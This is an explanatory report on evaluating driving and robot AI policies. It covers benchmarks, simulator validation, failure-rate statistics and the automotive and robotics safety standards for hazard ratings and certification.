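Open-loop tests are easy to run because they need only recordings, but a good score is weak evidence that a model drives well. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' path errors with their scores in a closed-loop simulator in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. UniAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, with an error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

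*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a real van. The team fine-tuned a driving model called LTF on 2,667 samples recorded near their test route, and its error fell on recordings it hadn't trained on. The original model had completed all five trips along the 143-metre route, but the fine-tuned one drifted out of its lane on both of its trips, and the safety driver had to take over.

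The driving benchmark NAVSIM gets more out of recordings by checking what a planned path would lead to. The model plans four seconds of driving, and the benchmark moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5E) / 12

N measures whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, and D measures whether it stays in the drivable area. T measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and E measures progress along the route. N and D multiply the rest of the score, so a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero however smooth it is.

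Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop driving score. They found that progress accounted for most of this, with a correlation of 0.83 by itself, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. One of the models, SafeDrive, scored highest for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the version of the simulator test used here scores speed separately and relaxes the time limit.

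In replay, the other road users don't react to the tested car, an inherent limit that *DriveE2E* (2025) acknowledges for its own benchmark of 800 recorded traffic scenes at 15 junctions. Replay is almost useless for testing how a robot hands someone a cup, because the recorded person would reach for the place where the original robot held it, even if the tested robot was holding it somewhere else.

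### Closed-loop driving tests

The most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving models is Bench2Drive, which runs in the open-source simulator CARLA. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes the benchmark's 220 routes as about 150 metres long and including situations such as motorway merges and unprotected turns. The score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. The benchmark averages these scores over all routes and separately reports the share of routes completed without infractions.

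Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. UniAD, published in 2023, scores 45.81 out of 100. *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026), which adds software that manages an existing driving model as it runs, reported 97.71. With scores now near the maximum, researchers have moved on to harder tests such as *Fail2Drive* (2026), which checks whether models can handle unusual conditions. On that test, the AutoMoT model scored 74.8 alone and 87.4 with ROSE-Drive. Its success rate rose from 64% to 89%, so it still failed on about one route in nine.

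Some of the older scores reflect the test software more than the models. Bench2Drive's standard controller is supposed to turn a model's planned path into steering, but *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that it often steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it overrode the model in more than half of all frames. With this controller, a dummy program that ignored all the sensors and drove at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.57. Two models were retested on a ten-route subset with the override switched off. UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score barely changed.

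The benchmark's comfort score had a different fault. It checked each second of driving for sudden movements, so a stationary car passed every check. Across eight models, the score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent standing still. A robot test could easily repeat this mistake, since a humanoid standing still in a kitchen also makes no sudden movements.

### Blocked cameras and late commands

Bench2Drive-Robust, published in May 2026, adds the kinds of disturbance that occur in real driving. Huang and colleagues included two of these, blocked cameras and dropped frames, in a study of 1,085 simulated drives.

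Researchers simulated blocked cameras by blacking out a random rectangle in every image. At a severity setting of 50, the share of routes with a collision rose by 30 percentage points for models that relied on forward-facing cameras, while models with six cameras did no worse. At a setting of 80, every model failed. They also simulated dropped frames by freezing the images for up to three seconds at a time, but collision rates stayed near normal because the models still received the car's current speed and position.

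Late commands were far more dangerous. SimLingo, a leading model, needs about 600 milliseconds to produce a plan. The researchers gave it a deadline of 500 milliseconds and made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan was late. The car then collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Fine-tuning can't fix this, because training a network on more data doesn't make it run faster.

Robot models have the same problem. Huang and colleagues timed six of them on recorded tasks and measured between 27.5 and 385 milliseconds per prediction. At 25 commands a second, the slowest would be nearly ten commands late, so such models usually output a short sequence of movements at once. The arm may be acting on old images while it carries out that sequence.

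Changing the traffic around a car also exposes weaknesses. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving planners trained by imitation do badly when the kind of scene changes, especially among pedestrians. That is discouraging for reusing such planners in robots, which will mostly work among people on foot.

### Small changes to familiar robot tasks

Robot models often get nearly perfect scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks. Several of the models described earlier scored about 98%. The standard version has four groups of ten tasks, and developers usually run each task 50 times. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a robot can do well by repeating a memorised movement.

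When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, the success rate of models that had completed over 90% of the standard tasks fell to 0.0%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change separately and found that moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose could reduce success from 95% to below 30%.

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions had little effect on the models, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. A robot that always picks up the bowl will pass any test that rewords "pick up the bowl", but it may also pick up the bowl when told to leave it alone.

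Newer models lose less, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the tests and training data differ. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model completed 96.75% of 2,000 standard trials and 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones, without any training on the alterations. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) increases each disturbance in three steps. For a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, shifting the camera reduced success from 63% at the mildest step to 46% and then 29%. Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand reduced it from 59.5% to 16.5%, and typing errors in the instruction reduced it from 61% to 42.5%. But when distracting objects were added, success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the intended severity increased, so a scene designed to be harder isn't always harder for the model.

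RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, with tidy scenes and versions in which features such as lighting, background and clutter vary randomly. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that FastWAM, a policy trained only on tidy scenes, completed 77.8% of tasks in those scenes and 1.9% in the randomised ones.

Their own system, RoboScript, nearly eliminated the drop. It uses a general model, here GPT-6.1 Sol, without training a network for the task. The model studies one demonstration, practises in a simulator and writes notes about what worked, such as which part of an object to grasp. It then controls the robot through software tools that locate objects and plan movements.

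| Test | Model | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Several VLAs | Over 90% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Several VLAs | 95% | Below 30% for the worst changes |
| RoboSeed | ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.03% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | FastWAM | 77.8% | 1.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboScript | 83.6% | 83.2% |

Fang and colleagues attribute the result to storing knowledge as descriptions of objects and steps, which stay true when the lighting changes. If they are right, the most robust controller for a home robot may contain little or nothing from a driving network. But RoboScript still failed about one task in six, and it was tested in the same simulator where it had practised.

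### World models as test tools

A world model can save engineers from building a simulator's scenes by hand or reconstructing them from recordings. Nvidia's driving simulator, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), learned from about 21,000 hours of driving video. A test begins with one camera image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a simple map that shows lanes as lines and other road users as boxes. It then repeats a loop:

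1. The driving policy receives the latest images and chooses a path.
2. A separate program, AlpaSim, moves the car and the other road users.
3. OmniDreams draws what the car's cameras would record next.

Developers can change the text prompt to make it snow, or put an unusual animal in the first image, and watch how the policy responds. But the generated video gets worse over time. On a measure of how far it differs from real video, where lower is better, the first five seconds of a 20-second test scored 95.5 and the last five scored 268.4. If a policy fails late in a test, engineers have to check whether the policy made a mistake or the video was inaccurate.

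OmniDreams only has to draw the scene, because AlpaSim tracks where everything is and a program can use the vehicles' bounding boxes to check whether they have touched. To simulate a robot's grasp, a world model also has to generate the outcome, and a wrong outcome can look as realistic as a right one.

Alibaba's Qwen team has built one world model for both driving and robot manipulation. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes training it on 8.6 million pairs of video and text, of which about 5.9 million show manipulation and only 200,000 show driving. The team converted every action into words so that the model could cover more than 20 kinds of machine. The model takes an image and an instruction, such as "grasp the red cup and lift it vertically", and generates a video of the result.

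The report suggests using the model to evaluate robot policies, but a text description omits details of a policy's actual commands. The same sentence can describe a gentle grip, a crushing one, or a grasp aimed two centimetres too far to the left, so the generated video may show a success that the real commands would not have produced. The model ranked first on two video benchmarks and received perfect physics scores on a third. Those scores measure whether videos obey gravity and conserve mass, so a video of a cup staying in a robot's hand could score well even if the real cup would have slipped.

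Nvidia separates driving and robotics more. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents Cosmos-Predict2.5, the general video model from which Nvidia made OmniDreams. Its specialised versions, which each need their own validation, include one for seven-camera driving video and one that takes a robot's actions as input.

Google DeepMind has made the more direct comparison that robot testing needs. In December 2025 it reported using its video model Veo to predict how eight versions of its Gemini Robotics policies would perform on five tasks with a two-armed robot, then checking the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Veo correctly predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone near the robot, which may be the best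 use of such models. When a generated video shows an unsafe movement, engineers can check for that movement on the real robot, even if the video gets some details wrong.

### How to validate a simulator

To validate a simulator, developers run several policies both in it and on the real machine, then compare the success rates. Suppose they get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
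|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 45% |
| D | 30% | 10% |

The simulator puts B and C in the wrong order, even though the correlation between the two columns is high, at 0.94. All its success rates are also between 15 and 30 points too low.

The 2024 paper on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tests, proposed a measure of ranking errors. For each policy, the measure takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these values over all the policies. Here the values are 0 for A, 10 points for B, 10 for C and 0 for D, so the average is 5 points. Ranking two policies in the wrong order counts as a larger error when their real success differs more.

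A simulator that ranks policies correctly is enough for a developer choosing which one to improve. A safety argument requires an accurate failure rate, and a simulator that doubled every success rate would still correlate perfectly with real-world success rates. The simulator must also be accurate about the outcomes that matter for safety. It may accurately predict whether a robot delivers a cup but be badly wrong about how hard the robot's elbow hits someone on the way.

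Nvidia checked OmniDreams against its older simulator, NuRec, which reconstructs real scenes from recordings. It ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in each simulator, and the policies ranked in the same order in both. There are 24 possible orders, so a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The order was also fairly easy to guess, because three of the four policies were the same model with four cameras, two cameras and one. Because NuRec is accurate near the path the recording car took, Nvidia treats it as a stand-in for reality and counted an incident only if the simulated car was within four metres of that path. This leaves out the cases where a policy strays furthest from what a human driver did.

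Real-world trials can reverse a benchmark ranking. On the NAVSIM benchmark, a model called DriveVA scored 91.2 and LTF scored 84.1. In Huang and colleagues' van, LTF completed all five of its trips and DriveVA completed none of its five. DriveVA typically took 1.5 seconds to turn a camera image into a finished plan, longer than the 1.2 seconds the researchers allowed, and NAVSIM doesn't score computing time.

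### Why contact is harder to simulate than traffic

A driving simulator can describe most road users with a box, a direction and a speed. It also doesn't need to be very precise about friction in normal driving, because a small error in the friction coefficient causes only a small error in stopping distance. A car braking from 10 m/s needs 6.4 metres to stop if the coefficient between its tyres and the road is 0.8, and 7.3 metres if it is 0.7.

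A small error in simulating a grasp can change the outcome. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram cup, which weighs 2.9 newtons, between two fingers that each press with a force of 4 newtons. Friction can support up to 8μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the simulator assumes that μ is 0.5, the grip can support 4 newtons and the simulated cup stays put. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.3, the grip can support only 2.4 newtons and the cup falls.

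The robot could squeeze a paper cup harder to avoid dropping it, but it might then crush the cup, so the simulator also has to get the cup's stiffness right. Soft objects are even more difficult to simulate. A towel, for example, has no fixed shape, and its folds determine what happens when the robot pulls a corner. Skin and clothing are also soft, so simulators are least reliable for contact with people, which matters most for safety.

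Engineers can deal with some of this by varying the friction, weight and stiffness in the simulator and keeping only policies that work across the whole range. That helps if the range includes the real values. For the cup, testing over a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would have missed the problem.

### What real trials can prove

Trials on real robots avoid these errors, but they are slow, and laboratories often choose tasks that suit their own robots. RoboArena, introduced in 2025, reduces that bias by spreading the work over seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and says which did better. More than 600 paired evaluations produced a ranking of seven policies. The ranking shows which policies evaluators preferred, but all seven could still be too unreliable for use in a home.

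AutoEval, also from 2025, saves time by testing robots around the clock with almost no human involvement. A trained classifier uses camera images to label each trial a success or failure, and a separate learned policy puts the objects back for the next trial. But a classifier trained to recognise a closed drawer would mark a trial as a success even if the arm had slammed into the cabinet first.

Developers also tend to read too much into a short run of successes. Suppose a robot hands over a cup correctly 20 times out of 20. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound:

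(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The robot could therefore still fail about 14% of the time. At 50 handovers a day, that would be seven failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The calculation works only if the developers choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep testing until they get 20 successes in a row, even a poor robot will eventually pass.

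LTF's five successful trips in the van are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Small trials can still reveal a large difference. After fine-tuning, LTF failed both of its trips. If the two versions were equally good and two of the seven trips were going to fail, the chance that both failures would be the fine-tuned model's is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That is reason enough not to release the fine-tuned version. Detecting a modest improvement takes far more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a robot that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, developers would need about 435 trials of each.

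Running more trials under the same conditions doesn't show how a model will perform when the scene changes. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the RoboSeed model succeeded in all 500 trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.6%. On altered versions of those tasks, it failed 418 times out of 2,518, or 16.6%. The bound was correct only for the ten original tasks. Testers of a home robot would learn more from 20 trials, each in a different kitchen, than from 500 trials in the same kitchen.

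### Successful runs that cause harm

On most robot benchmarks, a robot that puts a cup on the shelf gets the same score whether or not it hits someone's hand on the way. Driving benchmarks penalise collisions, but they can still give the less safe car a higher score. On Bench2Drive, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. The benchmark's separate success rate counts both as failures.

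An average score can also stay the same while collisions become more common. Huang and colleagues cropped the camera images for two driving models to 60% of their width and height. The models completed about as much of their routes as before, but the share of routes with a collision rose from 6.7% to 40% for one model and from zero to 20% for the other.

Refusals cause the opposite problem. Suppose a test scores robots on how many of 100 household requests they complete, and ten of the requests are dangerous. A robot that does everything it is told scores 100%, and one that declines only the dangerous requests scores 90%. Chang and colleagues avoided this by testing only requests that a robot should decline, but a robot that refused everything would get full marks on their test. A useful benchmark has to include both safe and dangerous requests and score each group separately.

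The main scores of the benchmarks covered here leave large gaps:

| Benchmark | Collisions | Contact force | Near misses | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Yes, with a heavier penalty for pedestrians | No | No | Only if it affects the rest of the route |
| NAVSIM | At-fault collisions | No | Yes, through time to collision | Version 2 starts some tests from a disturbed position |
| OmniDreams tests | Front, side and rear collisions | No | No | No |
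| LIBERO and the altered versions above | No | No | No | Only if the task is completed |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | No | No | No | Only if the task is completed |

Among newer tests, *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers 300 dangerous driving scenarios with a more detailed collision score, and *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) separates collisions from other failures such as leaving the road. For robot arms, a LIBERO variant called SafeLIBERO adds obstacles and measures how often the arm avoids them. That measure suits an arm reaching past a vase, but not one handing an object to a person, because the arm has to approach the person to do the task.

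Developers could start by sorting every trial into four groups: completed safely, completed with harm, not completed but safe, and not completed with harm. A correct refusal would go in the third group. If one robot completed 95 of 100 tasks but struck someone too hard in five of them, and another completed 88 and hurt nobody, these groups would show a difference in safety that success rates alone would not. Even with no harm in 100 trials, the second robot's harm rate could still be as high as 3%.

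Engineers would have to measure force to decide what counts as harm. A simulator can easily record the force of every contact, but the readings depend on stiffness and friction, the values it is most likely to get wrong. Real trials in which a robot hands over an object could use a dummy hand with pressure sensors in place of a person's. Engineers could then simulate the same handover and compare the two force readings before relying on the simulator for thousands of cases they can't stage.

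## Automotive and robotics safety standards compared

Engineers use safety standards to determine how hard a robot may press on a person, how often a safety function may fail and who has to check their work. Most of these standards are voluntary and come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but a company that ignores them will find it harder to convince regulators, customers and courts that its machine is safe. A carmaker that starts building robots has to work with a second set of standards, and its automotive certificates count for little under them.

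### Standards and laws for self-driving cars

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at dusk. Which standard covers the failure depends on the cause.

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a computer fault that freezes a camera image. It applies to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Developers have to identify each hazard, rate it, and use design and testing methods strict enough for that rating. The standard does not cover "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken.

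If the camera works but the network fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the failure falls under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers following it search for situations in which a fault-free system performs badly, and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations.

The network may have missed her because its training images contained few people in dark clothes. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such AI components. Developers must set requirements for the component and its data, test the component against them, and monitor it in use. In November 2024, a month before the standard was published, Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to a system's whole life.

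ISO 34502 might have helped the test team think of dusk in advance. It provides a method for building test scenarios by varying what hampers the sensors, what other road users do and what disturbs the car's motion, such as a gust of wind. UL 4600 covers the safety case, which brings all this evidence together. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, but doesn't prescribe a design.

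| Document | Main subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | 2018 edition in use; third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components and their data | Published in 2024 |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based testing | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Third edition published in 2023 |
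| UN rules on automated driving | Safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of automated driving systems before sale | In force since 2022 |
| NHTSA's reporting order | Crash reports in the US | In force since 2021, amended in June 2025 |

ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft third edition of ISO 26262 on 14 October, so voting will run until early January. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027.

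### Standards and laws for robots

Which safety standards apply to a robot depends on where it works and how it stays upright. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for integrators, the companies that install robots at a site. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because whether an arm can safely share space with people depends on the whole application. It also incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, which sets separation and force limits for robots working near people.

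The part of the standard for manufacturers requires an arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, which a standing humanoid can't do. The standard excludes consumer products for the home, service robots that interact with the public, medical robots and equipment for lifting people.

ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes and businesses. The published edition dates from 2014, and in June 2026 ISO listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting formal approval. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, so the new text is probably out or close to publication.

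Neither standard was written for humanoids in factories. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028.

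The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public can't freely enter. It would therefore cover Xpeng's humanoid IRON on a factory floor but not in a showroom open to customers, where ISO 13482 would be the natural choice. If a hospital used the same robot to lift patients, rules for medical devices might apply. By contrast, a car generally stays under the same standards on any street.

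The EU's Machinery Regulation is a law that covers both industrial and household machines. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't cover road vehicles that need type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model, so a car's approval doesn't help a robot meet the regulation. The regulation requires that a control system with "self-evolving behaviour" never take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. A warehouse robot's manufacturer can define both, but a company selling a humanoid that does whatever its owner asks would have trouble defining the task.

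| Document | Main subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition; replacement at final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13849-1 | How reliable a machine's safety functions must be | Current edition published in 2023 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
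| EU Machinery Regulation | Legal requirements for machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### Rating one hazard in a car

Both industries rate a hazard first and then decide how reliable the protection against it must be. For example, an electronic fault could stop either a car or a humanoid robot from reacting to a person ahead.

Under ISO 26262, engineers combine the fault with a driving situation and call the result a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a car's lights going out on a dark, winding country road. The engineers then rate the event on three scales:

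- **Severity (S0 to S3)** ranges from no injury to injuries that are probably fatal.
- **Exposure (E0 to E4)** is how often the situation arises. E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of operating time.
- **Controllability (C0 to C3)** is how likely people are to avert the harm. At least 99% would manage it at C1, at least 90% at C2 and fewer than 90% at C3.

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them:

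| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management is enough |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 10 | ASIL D |

At 50 km/h, hitting a pedestrian could easily be fatal, so severity is S3. Pedestrians are near the road for much of a city drive, so exposure is E4. If an attentive driver is supervising the system, and 95% of such drivers would brake in time, controllability is C2. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, the pedestrian would have to jump clear. Fewer than 90% would manage that, so controllability becomes C3 and the result is ASIL D.

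ASIL D requires the strictest development methods and independent review. Its usual target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

### Rating the same hazard in a robot

For robots, engineers use ISO 13849-1 to find the required performance level (PL) of each safety function, from a for the lowest risk to e for the highest. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, describes three yes-or-no choices. Severity is S1 for injuries that normally heal and S2 for permanent injury or death. Exposure is F1 if people are seldom or briefly at risk and F2 if they are often or continuously at risk. Avoidance is P1 if people can escape under certain conditions and P2 if they scarcely can. The choices lead to these levels:

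| Severity and exposure | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1, F1 | a | b |
| S1, F2 | b | c |
| S2, F1 | c | d |
| S2, F2 | d | e |

A 60-kilogram humanoid that walks into someone at 1 m/s may knock them down or fall on top of them, so severity is S2. People are often nearby in both a busy warehouse and a home, so exposure is F2. The rating then depends on whether they can get out of the way.

The 2023 edition breaks this judgement into five factors. Engineers give each factor an A, a B or, for some factors, a C. Any C, or three Bs, means P2. No more than one B means P1, and with two Bs and no C the engineers decide from the circumstances. The ratings below are one plausible assessment of the humanoid:

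| Factor | Warehouse with trained workers | Home with a toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the machine | Specialists (A) | Laypeople (B) |
| Speed of the dangerous part | Medium (B) | Medium (B) |
| Chance of getting out of the way | At least 50% (A) | Under 50% (B) |
| Chance of noticing the danger | At least 50% (A) | Under 50% (B) |
| Complexity of the operation | Low (A) | Medium to high (B) |
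| Result | P1, so PL d | P2, so PL e |

PL d allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million, and PL e is ten times stricter. Moving the robot from the warehouse to the home therefore tightens the requirement by a factor of ten, even if its code stays the same. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) records a similar shift for an orchard vehicle that might run into people. The vehicle's developers chose P1 for their own tests and P2 for commercial use.

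Engineers can disagree about these choices. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) chose PL c for the UR3, a small arm, which is one level below the usual requirement for industrial robots. ISO 10218:2025 leaves less room for judgement. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it requires PL d unless the arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, in which case PL b is enough. A humanoid's arm would usually exceed at least one of those limits.

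Engineers can't convert between ASILs and performance levels, even though the two scales look alike. For example, the standards use different thresholds for avoidance. If 60% of people could avoid the harm, ISO 26262 would assign C3, its worst controllability class, because anything below 90% is C3. Under ISO 13849-1, the same 60% is rated A and may help lower the rating to P1. A robot company that copied its avoidance estimates from one analysis to the other could end up with the wrong level.

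### What a performance level leaves out

To show that a safety function reaches its required level, engineers assess four things: whether it has a backup channel, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures it detects, and whether one event could disable both channels. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* applies these criteria to a pair of heavy-duty switches, whose lifetime manufacturers measure in switching cycles. Purely electronic parts have a failure rate that engineers can use directly. A humanoid's balancing policy has no established cycle lifetime or failure rate.

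A high performance level is also weak evidence of how well a neural network recognises people. A robot's camera and computer might break so rarely that their failure rate satisfies PL e, but the robot could still walk into a crouching toddler because its network misses one in twenty.

Carmakers have ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, for this type of failure. The robot standards above include no counterpart, so robot makers have to look for such failures in their general risk assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, covers functional safety and AI, and *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a move towards treating random faults and deliberate attacks together. But the report only offers guidance, so a robot maker can't certify a person detector against it.

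A robot maker could borrow ISO 21448's method, which doesn't depend on roads. The company's engineers would list the situations that might cause the detector to fail, such as a child under a table or a person behind a glass door, and test each one. However, the lists of situations that carmakers have built up over the years are specific to roads.

### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262's controllability rating assumes that someone can avert the harm when a function fails. In an ordinary car this is usually the driver, who can brake or steer. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) argues that the rating can't apply directly to a driverless car. Three of the paper's six authors work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, and so have a direct interest in how the standard treats driverless vehicles.

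CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), an EU-funded glossary, gives the 2018 ISO 26262 definition of controllability, which covers the reactions of "the persons involved", including people near the vehicle. Engineers can therefore rate a driverless car by asking whether a pedestrian could escape. Quoting a definition that mentions only the driver's reactions slightly overstates the difficulty of rating such cars. The rating will usually be C3, the least controllable class, so it is valid but not very informative.

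Shinde and colleagues propose two additions. **Transferability** is the car's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault causes harm. **Predictability** is how well people around the car can anticipate its next movement before they have to commit to their own.

Transferability grades run from T0, a seamless switch to a full backup, to T3, no usable backup. A company can't claim a grade from its design alone. It has to state the type of fault, the conditions, the time available and where the vehicle stopped, along with the success rate and its confidence interval. The grade depends on the lower end of that interval. The humanoid that came to a stable halt in all 12 of its cut-link tests would get credit for a success rate of only about 78%.

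The proposal also compares the grade a company designed for with the grade its tests support:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

A humanoid that kneels when its main computer fails might have a designed grade of T1, a reliable but limited fallback. If tests show that it falls when kneeling on a staircase while carrying a box, the achievable grade there is T3 and ΔT is 2. Under the proposal, a gap that large invalidates the claim for those conditions, so the company would have to change the robot or keep it off the stairs.

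This is a useful way to report evidence, and it would suit robots at least as well as lorries. Putting transferability into the ASIL calculation is riskier. Under ISO 26262, engineers must rate a hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms have to be. If a good backup lowered the rating, it would lower the standard that the backup had to meet. Engineers could avoid this by leaving the driverless car at C3 and using the new measures as evidence that the backup works.

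Predictability would be harder to apply in a home. The proposal requires separate estimates for each type of observer, such as pedestrians, cyclists and lorry drivers. A robot maker would have to add estimates for toddlers, who may not understand that a robot leaning forward is about to take a step.

### A car's computer inside a robot

A chip supplier often doesn't know which car its product will go into. ISO 26262 therefore allows suppliers to develop a safety element out of context, which is a chip, a program or another part that they design without a particular vehicle in mind. It works as follows:

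1. The supplier writes down assumptions about how customers will use the part.
2. It develops and tests the part for a chosen ASIL under those assumptions.
3. It lists the assumptions in a safety manual.
4. The customer checks each one against the actual product. If one doesn't hold, the customer changes the product, asks for a different part or shows that the difference is harmless.

The certificate is only worth something to a customer who completes the fourth step. The table shows how some plausible assumptions for a driving computer might fare in a humanoid:

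| Subject | Assumption for a car | Situation in a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a fault | The computer switches off its outputs and a backup stops the car | The robot falls if the same computer keeps it balanced |
| Time to react | 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres | The robot may miss five balance updates |
| Operating life | 15,000 hours | About two years at 20 hours a day |
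| Surroundings | −40°C to 105°C, with road vibration | Milder temperatures, but falls on to hard floors |
| Supervision | A second computer monitors the first | The robot may have only one |

The balance figure comes from China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They require the robot to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They also recommend controlling each joint at least once a millisecond, so the joints could miss 100 commands in the same 100-millisecond pause. A delay that safety engineers had good reasons to accept in a car may cause a robot to fall.

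Nvidia sells to both industries. Its Halos programme combines safety work on chips, software and simulation for self-driving cars, and the company now applies it to robots. Nvidia vice president Rev Lebaredian says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* that the hardware and software for cars and robots overlap a great deal. That overlap is a fair reason to reuse the parts, and Agility's humanoid Digit already runs its person detection on Nvidia technology that came from cars.

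As the customer, Agility still has to check the assumptions behind Nvidia's part. If Nvidia assumed that switching off is safe, Agility has to add something that lowers the robot to the floor in a controlled way. Even if every assumption holds, the certificate covers only the computer, not the neural network that runs on it.

Years of use in cars can also support a claim about the chip through ISO 26262's "proven in use" argument, which depends on the part and its conditions of use staying much the same. The argument could help with faults caused by age or heat, but driving hours don't show how well the chip's soldered joints would survive a robot's falls.

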